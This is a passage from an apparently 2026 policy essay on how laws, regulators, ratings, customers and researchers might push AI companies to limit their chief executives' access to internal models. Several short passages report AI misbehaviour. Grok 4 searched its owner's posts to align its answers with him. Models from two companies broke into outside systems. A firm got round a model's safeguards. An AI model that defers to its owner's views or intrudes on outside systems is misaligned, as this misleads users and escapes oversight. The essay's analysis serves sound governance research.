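Until the department writes its rules, a company has some reason to adopt a sensible control early, in the hope that the department will copy it. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), so a good rule in one state could spread to others.

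### The European code and the board

The European Union comes closest to assigning responsibility at the top of a company. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* explains that Commitment 8 of the code requires a company to document who is responsible for checking how it manages serious risks. The results of those checks must go to the board or an equivalent body.

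A board that receives those results doesn't need to rely as much on the chief executive's account. But the company chooses who does the checking, and the same paper cites a warning that auditors may struggle to stay independent in founder-led companies.

The code also requires signatories to "protect against insider threats" and to tell the EU's AI Office how they have used a model, including to build other models. Delaney and colleagues think the code arguably covers internal use, though less clearly than the American laws do. Although these provisions do not exempt chief executives, they do not require anyone else to approve a chief executive's access.

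The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, that is up to $1.5 billion, enough to concern its board. The Act's code of practice applies only to companies that sign it, and Meta, whose board has the least power over its chief executive, declined to sign in 2025.

### Can staff safely report a leader?

SB 53 has one clause clearly written with misconduct by company leaders in mind. Large developers must run an anonymous channel through which certain employees can report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. The company must share these reports with its officers and directors every quarter, but need not share a report with anyone accused in it. A complaint about the chief executive should therefore reach the other directors. However, the clause does not forbid telling the accused about a report, and the person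 running the channel may work for the chief executive.

The law is fairly tough on retaliation. An employee only has to show that the report probably contributed to their dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) still counts the secure channel and the duty to remind staff of their rights as progress.

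The head of infrastructure in the first section's example might not qualify. But breaking into a regulator's computers is a crime, and California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected crime to the authorities. Both laws may fail to protect an employee who reports conduct that is alarming but legal, which could include a chief executive's use of an unreleased model to plan a campaign against hostile legislators.

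The RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, so New York staff must rely on the state's general employment law. EU law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors and directors. Once a company lists its shares, American federal law also protects employees who report suspected fraud on shareholders. An Anthropic employee who learned that the company had lied to investors about its access controls could use that law.

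| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Published framework, with regular risk summaries to the state | Much the same, but the state must agree to less frequent summaries | Account to the AI Office of how the company has used its models |
| Insiders | Protection of unreleased weights | Protection of unreleased weights | Protection against insider threats |
| Responsibility at the top | No named executive | Three contacts for inquiries | Board receives the results of risk checks |
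| Does it bind the chief executive? | Only if the company's own framework does | Only if the company's own framework does, unless the state adds a rule | Only if the company's own arrangements do |

### How two attorneys general bargained with OpenAI

In 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured a safety committee at OpenAI that can halt a release over the chief executive's objection, which none of these rules requires. They could do so because a charity controlled OpenAI. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of Delaware charities, which in OpenAI's case meant all of humanity. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities with assets in the state. OpenAI would have taken a serious risk by restructuring while either official was ready to oppose it.

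Jennings opened her review in October 2024, after news of OpenAI's plan to end the non-profit's control, and hired outside lawyers and an investment bank to examine the plan. The negotiations went on for months after OpenAI gave up on ending that control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) calls OpenAI's final commitments "a condition" of her decision not to object. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), Bonta agreed not to object as long as the information OpenAI had given him was accurate and complete.

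SoftBank's deadline for the restructuring probably helped the officials, because OpenAI could not afford to wait them out.

Bonta kept some continuing leverage over OpenAI. The company must give his office 21 days' notice before a change of control or mission, and pay for experts to review the change. Senior managers must be available to meet the office every quarter. A San Francisco court settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The memorandum also gives the safety committee an effective right to approve safety practices for developing models as well as deploying them. This is the best argument that the committee's power covers some internal use.

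The agreement has a large gap, though. The Foundation's own board decides whether to give up the special shares through which it controls the company. Bonta would receive notice, but the memorandum does not give him a veto, so he would have to find grounds to challenge the decision in court.

CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not respond to questions about how the Foundation would stay independent. A year later, only two of the Foundation's 11 directors, Kolter and Christiano, were not also on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of OpenAI. Christiano had joined about six weeks before the memorandum's deadline for adding a second such director. OpenAI thus did what the agreement required and little more, though it might have done less without an agreement.

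Officials cannot repeat this with Anthropic, Meta or SpaceX, because no charity controls them. But officials could gain similar leverage wherever a company needs their consent, for example to a merger, a large government contract or a licence to train models. The state AI laws mostly do not use this kind of leverage. To operate in New York, large developers must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee, but they do not have to show that anyone can refuse their chief executive.

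### What Washington rewards

The federal government can also withhold consent, and in 2026 it did so without asking who checks a company's leaders. Its stated policy is to regulate lightly. DWT describes an executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". In November, Bloomberg reported that President Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". A company gains less by putting checks on its leaders early when a strict law looks less likely.

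Companies can submit models to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation before release. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) points out that they can withdraw, and that the centre's $15 million budget is too small for systematic testing. But on 12 June 2026 the government used export controls to suspend access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 worldwide. The order followed a warning from another company that had found a way round the model's safeguards. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why.

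Sexton adds that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities but the government treated it very differently, and asks whether Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon played a part. In Sexton's view, officials now effectively have a standing veto over releases, and their decisions look "relationship-based". This is a suspicion, since the government gave no reasons, but companies have to plan for the possibility that Sexton is right.

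Suppose an order to withdraw a model would cost a company $1 billion. Political connections that cut the chance of such an order from 10% to 5% would be worth $50 million. Restricting the chief executive's access to the model would not reduce that chance if officials never ask about such restrictions. A chief executive with those connections is also more costly for the board to dismiss. State law offers little help if the chief executive's relationship with federal officials itself becomes the danger, because California and New York both exclude lawful federal activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk.

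Government review could plausibly make good records more valuable, because a company with evidence is better placed to persuade officials who can block a model. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that disclosure creates a record outsiders can use to check a company's later claims. They propose that companies disclose roughly how many employees can use internal models and how senior those employees are, which could show whether executives have access.

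Investigations are also becoming more common. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes a subpoena from California Attorney General Rob Bonta and reports, in the same week, of a widening federal inquiry into several developers. An honest chief executive facing such an inquiry would be glad to have complete logs.

The events of June count against this view for now, because Sexton found no systematic evaluation behind the Fable 5 order, so there was no obvious point at which better records would have helped. Compulsory review could change that. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would have private auditors verify companies' safety claims and report any imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend a model even during its development, when only insiders can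 use it. Sexton worries that the companies would pay their own auditors and that a political appointee would make the final decision. The bill would do more to restrain leaders if the auditors also had to read a sample of executives' sessions, because a company would have to keep logs of those sessions to pass the check.

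## Does public reputation reward companies that limit their leaders?

Customers could reward a company for limiting its leaders even without a law. Some would presumably rather buy from an AI company whose chief executive cannot secretly misuse its models, so a company known for such limits could charge more or win more business. But customers would have to know which companies have these limits, and using a chatbot doesn't show them who approved an executive's session with an internal model.

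### Two companies, one announcement

Imagine two AI companies that both announce that no executive can use an unreleased model without a second person's approval. One spends $10 million a year on a lock that enforces this rule, and the other has only issued a press release. If customers knew that a company had the lock, their extra business would add $40 million to its yearly profit. But they can't tell which company has it, so they give each announcement a 50% chance of being true, and each company gains $20 million a year before the cost of the lock.

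| | Lock and announcement | Announcement only |
|---|---|---|
| Extra profit from customers | $20 million | $20 million |
| Cost of the lock | $10 million | $0 |
| Net gain | $10 million | $20 million |

The honest company could double its gain by quietly removing the lock. If customers suspect this, they will stop paying for announcements, and neither company will have a commercial reason to build the lock. The economist George Akerlof described a similar problem with used cars in 1970, where buyers who can't recognise a good car won't pay enough for one.

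The result changes if a false announcement is likely to be exposed. Suppose exposure would cost a company $150 million. If the chance of exposure is one in ten each year, lying costs an average of $15 million a year, which is more than the lock costs. If the chance is one in a hundred, the average falls to $1.5 million, which is less than the lock costs. For a control on a chief executive's private sessions, the chance is probably closer to one in a hundred, because few people could notice a breach and most of them work for the chief executive.

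Outsiders can miss even a change in a company's legal status. Elon Musk's xAI became a benefit corporation in April 2023, a status similar to Anthropic's. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that xAI dropped that status in May 2024 but still claimed it in court a year later, before the change became widely known.

Vague wording also makes published safety policies hard to check. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Outsiders often could not tell from the wording whether a company had kept its commitments, or who had the final decision or a veto.

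A company with a real lock could make its claim harder to copy. Rosenbacke and colleagues want any claim of control to include a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. Under that standard, the company would name the approver, give the date from which the rule covered the chief executive, report how many requests the approver had refused, and let an outsider try to get past the lock, a test that a company with only a press release would fail.

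### Who could change Grok's instructions?

The best natural test of reputation came in 2025 from Grok, xAI's chatbot, which answers questions on Musk's social network, X. xAI writes Grok's system prompt, a set of standing instructions, and adding a few words to it can change the answers that millions of people get.

In February 2025, users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had added it without asking anyone and that Musk "was not involved at any point" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI removed the instruction. Babuschkin thought the system was working as it should. His view was reasonable, since users caught the change because they could read the prompt.

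On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI again blamed an employee's unauthorised change, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial* (2025). IT-Online reports that xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts. The company also promised to stop employees from changing them without review and to monitor Grok constantly.

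These were promises about employees. They did not say whose permission Musk needed.

When Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk said he would "fix that by morning". WBUR (2025) reports that Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's own concerns. The New York Times tested for such changes by putting 41 political questions to Grok under the different prompts xAI had used, and The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers to the political* summarises the results. In June Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media", and by 6 July xAI had told it to give "politically incorrect" answers. By 11 July its answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions. It still leaned left on subjects such as abortion, so the prompt gave xAI only partial control.

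Between those two dates, Grok also praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and said the cause was an update made on the night of 7 July, which had revived old instructions for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

The next version, Grok 4, sometimes looked up Musk's views before giving its own. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes asking it which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and seeing it search X for Musk's posts on the subject. xAI's explanation, which Willison quotes, was that the model had information about who made it and tried to align itself with the company. xAI then instructed it to rely on its own analysis. If the explanation is right, a model can start deferring to its owner without anyone ordering it to. Users noticed this time because Grok displayed its searches.

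### Which promises did xAI keep?

xAI did publish Grok's prompts, but the record had gaps. It blamed the July outburst partly on a line telling Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, points out that this line was missing from the published history, which xAI's staff updated by hand. When the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026, the latest update was from December 2025.

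It is harder to tell whether the review happened. Maginative reports that on 12 July 2025, two months after the promise, Musk posted that he had "spent several hours trying to solve this with the system prompt". A colleague may have reviewed his edits, but the review would have limited him only if that colleague could refuse them. Publication could expose a change afterwards but could not stop him from making it. If xAI had constant monitoring by July, it still did not stop the outburst for most of a day.

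Some former xAI staff describe the company as having little interest in such checks. In early 2026 one told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever" at xAI and that Musk regarded safety as censorship, according to Futurism's *Safety Last*. Another, Devin Kim, is suing xAI and says it fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). These are accusations from former employees, and Kim left on bad terms.

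### Did xAI lose users or contracts?

Many people objected to what Grok said, but xAI's business grew. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes complaints about an instruction to assume that the media are biased. Appfigures' *Grok's Mobile Revenue More Than Doubled This Summer* (2025) estimates that the app's monthly revenue rose from $2.6 million in June to $6.8 million in August. According to a16z, a venture capital firm and xAI investor, mobile use rose nearly 40% in July.

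xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July and animated companions on 14 July, which probably explains most of the growth. Without the scandal it might have grown faster. Still, any users who left over the scandal were too few to outweigh the ones who came for the new features. Some of Musk's audience also wanted him to intervene, since his June complaint followed one from a user who found Grok too progressive.

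The clearest penalty was a brief one from the federal government. Wired's sources believed the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, had dropped a planned deal for Grok because of the antisemitic posts. FedScoop published the agency's reply that it treats all companies equally. More than 30 advocacy groups also objected to federal use of Grok, according to Datamation.

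On 25 September the GSA signed a deal anyway. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025) reports that agencies could buy Grok for 42 cents each until March 2027, less than the $1 a year that OpenAI charged. So the scandal may have delayed the deal by a couple of months. The deal's published terms did not limit what Musk could do to the model.

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Defense Department who would be responsible for any failures in its contract with xAI (*The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags*, Senator Warren's office, 2025).

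### How the AI Safety Index grades governance

If customers can't inspect companies themselves, experts might do it for them. Twice a year the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, publishes independent reviewers' grades of AI companies. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas.

One area, governance and accountability, has four indicators. The first is whether a company's legal structure lets it put safety ahead of profit. The other three concern whistleblowing: how much of its policy a company publishes, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. Reviewers decide how much weight to give each indicator.

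The grade for policy quality is based on 29 items, each scored out of ten. One item is whether staff have a separate channel for reports about senior executives, such as a direct line to a board committee.

| Company | Governance and accountability | Channel for reports about executives | Overall score (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | 0 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C− | 10 | 2.01 |
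| Meta | D+ | 0 | 1.32 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0 | 0.87 |
| Z.ai | F | 0 | 0.88 |
| xAI | F | 0 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0 | 0.33 |

Anthropic has the best governance grade, a B, but scores zero on the item most relevant to its leaders, which is whether an employee can report Dario Amodei to someone who doesn't work for him. The institute gives a zero when it finds no information, so Anthropic may have such a channel but not have described it. Either way, a reader who sees only the grade wouldn't learn whether the channel exists.

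The reviewers do want OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and they could not tell who at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives. But the institute relies mostly on public documents and companies' answers to a survey, and says it has to assume that official reports are truthful. A company that only announces a control on its leaders could therefore get the same grade as one that has put it in place.

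### Have the grades changed what companies do?

Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their dealings with regulators. Meta may be an example, as it rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a fuller safety framework. However, companies were updating their frameworks at the time because legal deadlines in the United States and Europe were approaching, so Meta may have been responding to the law rather than to the ratings.

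xAI went the other way. It fell from fourth place to seventh and, for the first time, did not answer the survey. Of the eight companies that the institute had also graded in winter 2025, its table shows four falling, one rising and three staying the same. Companies might have done worse without the grades, since there is no ungraded group to compare them with, but this is not what a strong incentive would look like.

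The retreat from earlier pledges is stronger evidence against reputation as an incentive. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. Some of the revised promises depend on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet its framework still got the highest grade, a B−.

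The companies weakened their pledges even though anyone could compare the old versions with the new ones. Weakening a control on executives that outsiders can't see would put their reputations at even less risk.

### Buyers who can ask for proof

A company's reputation should matter more to business and government customers than to individual chatbot subscribers. A bank that wants a model for thousands of employees can question the supplier, write the answers into a contract and send an auditor. In the earlier example, a single customer that brings in $15 million a year in profit could insist on inspecting the lock before buying, and that profit would more than cover the lock's cost.

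Such a customer has good reason to worry about a leader who can rewrite a model's instructions overnight. But the supplier can address that worry without limiting the leader. xAI sold businesses a version of Grok without the editorial prompts, which let them avoid Musk's changes while he remained free to make them. The Decoder reports that this version gave much more neutral answers to the same political questions.

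In early 2026 Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon unrestricted military use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. This is the best-known case of a company losing business over a limit, and it is decent evidence that Anthropic will give up business to keep a commitment. However, the limit applied to the customer, not Anthropic's leaders, and the customer punished the company for it. xAI, by contrast, has committed to military work "without ideological constraints", according to the Future of Life Institute.

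Even that limit is hard to check from outside. When an interviewer asked Amodei about Claude's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he didn't know how the military had used Claude, but that the use did not cross Anthropic's red lines because a human made the final decision.

The Pentagon later labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the label, and its majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. This argument is the closest these disputes came to the question of limiting a company's leaders. A military that fears a supplier might tamper with its model should want a rule that no executive can change the model alone. Such a rule would also make it harder to plant a secret loyalty in the model. But the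 dispute was about who decides how the military uses Claude, and the Pentagon is not known to have asked any supplier for such a rule.

Even a buyer that asked for controls on an AI company's leaders would mainly be protecting the model it had bought. If the company's chief executive used an unreleased model against a regulator, the service the company sells to a bank would still work as well as before.

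## Do researchers' choices of employer push companies toward limits?

Researchers can learn much more than customers can about who uses an internal model. The engineers who run the access system know whether the chief executive needs a second person's approval to use it, and their friends at other companies can ask them. Few people know how to train a frontier model, so those who do can choose their employer. If enough of them would rather work where somebody can refuse the chief executive, a company with such limits could hire them for lower pay or lose fewer of them to competitors.

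### What a limit could save on pay

Take a company with 1,000 researchers who each earn $2 million a year. A lock on executives' access costs it $2 million a year, as in the insurance example. A broader set of limits, which slows some research, costs $100 million.

| Who accepts 5% less pay in return for limits | Yearly saving | After paying for the lock | After paying for the broader limits |
|---|---|---|---|
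| All 1,000 researchers | $100 million | Gains $98 million | Breaks even |
| 300 researchers, who each negotiate their own pay | $30 million | Gains $28 million | Loses $70 million |
| 10 researchers, who each negotiate their own pay | $1 million | Loses $1 million | Loses $99 million |
| 300 researchers, but the company pays everyone the same | Nothing | Loses $2 million | Loses $100 million |

In the last row, the company has to offer enough to attract the 700 researchers who don't care about limits, so it saves nothing on the 300 who do. It might still gain by keeping people longer. If losing a researcher costs $10 million in delayed work, preventing one departure every five years would cover the cost of the lock.

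Even a weak preference among researchers for companies with binding controls on their leaders should make an inexpensive control worth adopting. Yet none of the leading companies is known to advertise one to recruits. Perhaps few recruits ask, or perhaps founders value their freedom more than the money they would save on recruiting.

### Do scientists accept less pay for something they value?

Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) is the best-known evidence that scientists accept lower pay for the freedom to do their own research. Stern asked postdoctoral biologists about all their job offers and compared the offers made to the same person. Offers that let the scientist pursue and publish their own research paid roughly a fifth to a quarter less. Comparing different people's offers would have hidden this, because the best scientists get both more freedom and more money.

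The sample was small, and publishing also helps a scientist's career, so some of the biologists may have accepted lower pay to advance their careers. Others might not have given up any pay. Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach asked more than 1,900 doctoral students how much extra pay they would want for giving up publication, and the answers varied widely.

Experiments on employers' social purpose are more relevant to limits, which mostly benefit other people. Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List (2019) set up a real company and advertised jobs to more than 1,100 job seekers. Describing the work as socially oriented brought in 25% more applicants, about the same effect as raising pay by 36%, and it attracted more productive workers. Emanuele Colonnelli and colleagues ran an experiment with Brazil's largest job platform and found that job seekers preferred companies with good environmental,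 social and governance practices. This preference was among the strongest in highly educated people.

AI researchers are highly educated, and they earn enough to afford to give up some pay. But a rule about who approves the chief executive's access is harder to explain in a job advert than a charitable purpose. None of these studies measured how much recruits value such a rule.

### Where AI researchers go

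SignalFire, a venture capital firm, tracked moves between AI companies in its 2025 report on technology talent. Anthropic had kept 80% of the people it had hired at least two years earlier, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way.

The ranking only partly fits the idea that researchers reward limits on leaders. Meta came last, and nobody can remove its chief executive. But DeepMind nearly matched Anthropic despite having nothing like its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and OpenAI did poorly although its non-profit board could dismiss Sam Altman. The ranking could also have other explanations. Anthropic was growing fast, which made its shares worth waiting for, and some of DeepMind's British staff had contracts that kept them from joining a competitor for up to a year.

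In the summer of 2025, Mark Zuckerberg tried to hire the best researchers for Meta. Sam Altman said Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Several of them joined Meta, so Zuckerberg's control of its shareholder votes did not deter them at the pay he offered. Zuckerberg told The Information that recruits wanted as much computing power and as few people to manage as possible.

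Dario Amodei said that Meta had hired relatively few people from Anthropic, and that some had refused even to talk to Zuckerberg. He put this down to their belief in the company's mission. He had an obvious interest in that explanation, though it is plausible. It is also not evidence of whether these employees wanted a check on Amodei himself.

Surveys don't show whether researchers' choices of employer push companies toward limits. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers what they would do if their employer took on military work they strongly opposed. More said they would object or avoid the project than said they would resign. Nobody seems to have published a survey asking AI researchers whether limits on a chief executive affected where they chose to work.

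### The departures from OpenAI in 2024

Some researchers have publicly explained why they left an AI company. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned in May 2024. In a post that Fortune (2026) quotes, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said his team had struggled to get enough computing power. He then joined Anthropic.

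Leike complained mainly about OpenAI's priorities, but governance was also an issue. OpenAI had publicly promised his team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, and Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never got it. A commitment that Altman could not set aside would have addressed that part of the complaint.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI that spring, told Vox that he had gradually lost trust in its leaders' ability to handle artificial general intelligence responsibly. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, moved to Anthropic in August because he wanted to concentrate on alignment and do more technical work himself, but he said OpenAI's leaders had supported alignment research.

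Kokotajlo also refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. That May, Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that departing employees could lose their vested shares, which they had already earned, unless they promised never to criticise the company. Kokotajlo expected his refusal to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to vested shares. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take those shares back. Within about a week of Piper's first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not take back their vested shares, and it released most of them from the promise not to criticise it.

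In this case, pressure from current and former staff removed a power that had helped shield OpenAI's leaders from criticism. The pressure worked quickly because the terms were in writing, a reporter had published them, and they threatened the pay of everyone at the company. A chief executive's unlogged session leaves much less for a reporter to publish and does not threaten staff pay.

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to:

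- drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation
- support a culture of open criticism
- promise not to punish people who go public after other channels have failed

The letter was partly about leaders. Its signatories wrote that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and said they did not think special corporate structures were enough to change this. But the letter's four requests would only help people warn about a leader, not give anyone the power to stop one.

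### Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026

Jacob Coxon had spent three years researching how to train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced that he was leaving Anthropic, and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 100 million views within days, according to Fortune, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, his warning that "the world is in peril" drew about a million views in two days.

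Coxon gave up unvested shares by leaving Anthropic. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had worked there for four months and that none of his shares in the company would vest until he had worked there for six. He still had shares in OpenAI.

The Anthropic researcher's reasons for resigning had little to do with limits on Amodei. He told Axios that he quit because of the pressure to win and the growing difficulty of monitoring the models, and that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. *Anthropic researcher resigns* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it but were "locked in a race to get there first". Restricting the chief executive's access would not have changed his mind. A veto over training or release that executives could not waive might have helped, because he feared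 that a company under pressure to race would "skip steps in the oversight process".

Four days after Coxon's post, Nolan reported Amodei's promise of permanent access for outside evaluators. The post may have led Amodei to make the promise sooner, but he had other reasons to make it. Models from both companies had broken into outside systems, and in July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter asking for tools to slow down automated AI development. Nolan thinks such concerns were part of why both companies took steps to pause training while they investigated. Any pause at OpenAI was limited, since the company told reporters it had begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August.

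### Leaving, or staying to object

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, describes the kind of choice facing Coxon and his colleagues. People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Their complaints have some force because they might leave. But the people who care most about a problem are often the first to go, and the organisation loses the members who would have complained most effectively.

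Resignations in protest can weaken a company's access controls. Suppose 20 people run the access system and six of them would report an improper request from the chief executive. If such a request goes to two of the 20 at random, there is a 52% chance that at least one of those two would report it. If four of the six resign in protest and people who would keep quiet replace them, the chance falls to 19%. The resignations might embarrass the company into adopting better rules, but if they don't, the chief executive is less constrained than before.

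Two of Coxon's colleagues stayed and spoke up. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone, put the risk at more than 10% within a decade, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, posted similar warnings in a personal capacity. Both could still see what the company was doing and argue with the people in charge. Hirschman saw a danger in this too, because leaders can get used to a critic on staff and carry on as before.

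Google's staff have pressed the company for limits by protesting and by resigning. In 2018 about 4,000 of them signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025. Some 20,000 employees also walked out in 2018 after The New York Times reported that Google had paid $90 million to a departing executive accused of sexual misconduct, which the executive denied. Google stopped forcing staff to take harassment claims to private arbitration, but it did not add an employee representative to the board as they had asked, which would have given them a lasting say over its leaders.

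### Unvested shares and automated research

Most staff also have a financial reason to stay and keep quiet. As of June 2026, private investors had most recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion (Nolan 2026, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*). It listed in November at about $1.5 trillion. Anyone who resigned in June gave up that gain on their unvested equity.

Employees with large unvested holdings may oppose a limit that slows the company down, and may want to keep a leader whom investors admire, as many of OpenAI's staff did in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the pay and promotion of whoever challenges a decision should not depend on its approval. Hardly anyone meets that condition at a company that pays in shares. One remedy is to pay cash instead of shares to the people who approve executives' access. A stock-market listing also helps a little, because staff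 can eventually sell their vested shares and no longer have most of their savings in their employer.

Researchers' bargaining power may not last. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve itself, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If automation cut the 1,000 researchers in the table to 100 at the same pay, the most that limits could save would fall from $100 million a year to $10 million. That is still more than the lock costs, but a tenth of what the broader limits cost.

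For a while, automation could instead give researchers more leverage. If AI did nine-tenths of the research and only a few people could do the rest, each of them could stall the whole company by leaving. But a chief executive can much more easily pick a few loyal people than a thousand, and can afford to pay them whatever they ask. Researchers who want limits would do better to ask for them now, and to favor limits that don't depend on the company still needing its researchers, such as a clause in its charter.

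### Anthropic's votes for employees

Anthropic's Class E shares partly limit its founders' power, because on Mowshowitz's reading the founders need employees' votes to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Employees who disagree can vote no without resigning or organising a petition. Their votes would still count if AI had taken over most of the research, though the remaining voters would be fewer and easier to hand-pick.

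Vonk (2026) points out in *Anthropic goes public* that employees hold these Class E shares on top of their regular ones. Class E shares pay no dividends, so they give nobody a reason to put profit first, though the regular shares still do.

The bigger weakness is that the vote seems only to let employees defend existing limits. Popular AI describes it as a vote on "specified protections". Employees can apparently help keep the trust's power over the board, but they can't dismiss the chief executive, demand the logs or add a new limit. If they side with the founders, their votes help remove the strongest check Anthropic has. The chief executive also has a good deal of influence over who gets hired, and so who votes. A secret ballot would make it safer for employees to oppose the founders, and counting only people hired before a dispute began would make the vote harder to pack.

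German law gives employees a more direct say. In companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers and unions fill half the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the top executives. The chair breaks ties, and shareholders can choose the chair if the two sides disagree. A similar board at an AI company would let employees act on evidence of a leader's misuse, but they would usually need at least one shareholder representative to agree.

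### Trusting the person in charge

Many researchers want to work for a careful company, but they don't necessarily want others to be able to stop its chief executive. Marks wrote that at AI companies, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Someone who believes this might prefer to let the most senior people act without checks, especially if the alternative is a board that knows less about AI.

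Employees of Mira Murati's company, Thinking Machines Lab, seemed to trust her with a great deal of power. The Information reported in 2025 that her vote on the board outweighed those of all the other directors combined. That summer, according to Wired, Meta approached more than a dozen of the company's roughly 50 employees and offered one of them more than $1 billion over several years. Meta disputed parts of that account. Nobody accepted at first, but co-founder Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in October.

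These researchers turned down very large sums to stay with a leader whose board could not outvote her, though some may have expected their own shares to be worth more, or may just have liked the work. A limit on the leader could make a company less attractive to people like them if they thought the board might one day use it to put someone they trusted less in charge.

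## Why do insider-threat programmes rarely bind top executives?

Most large technology companies have an insider-threat programme, a system for preventing and detecting harm by people with authorised access. Companies have good reasons to pay for one, since a departing engineer can take trade secrets and an angry administrator can wipe servers. But the programme's staff usually answer to the chief executive, who approves their budget and decides what happens to the people they catch.

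### How an ordinary programme works

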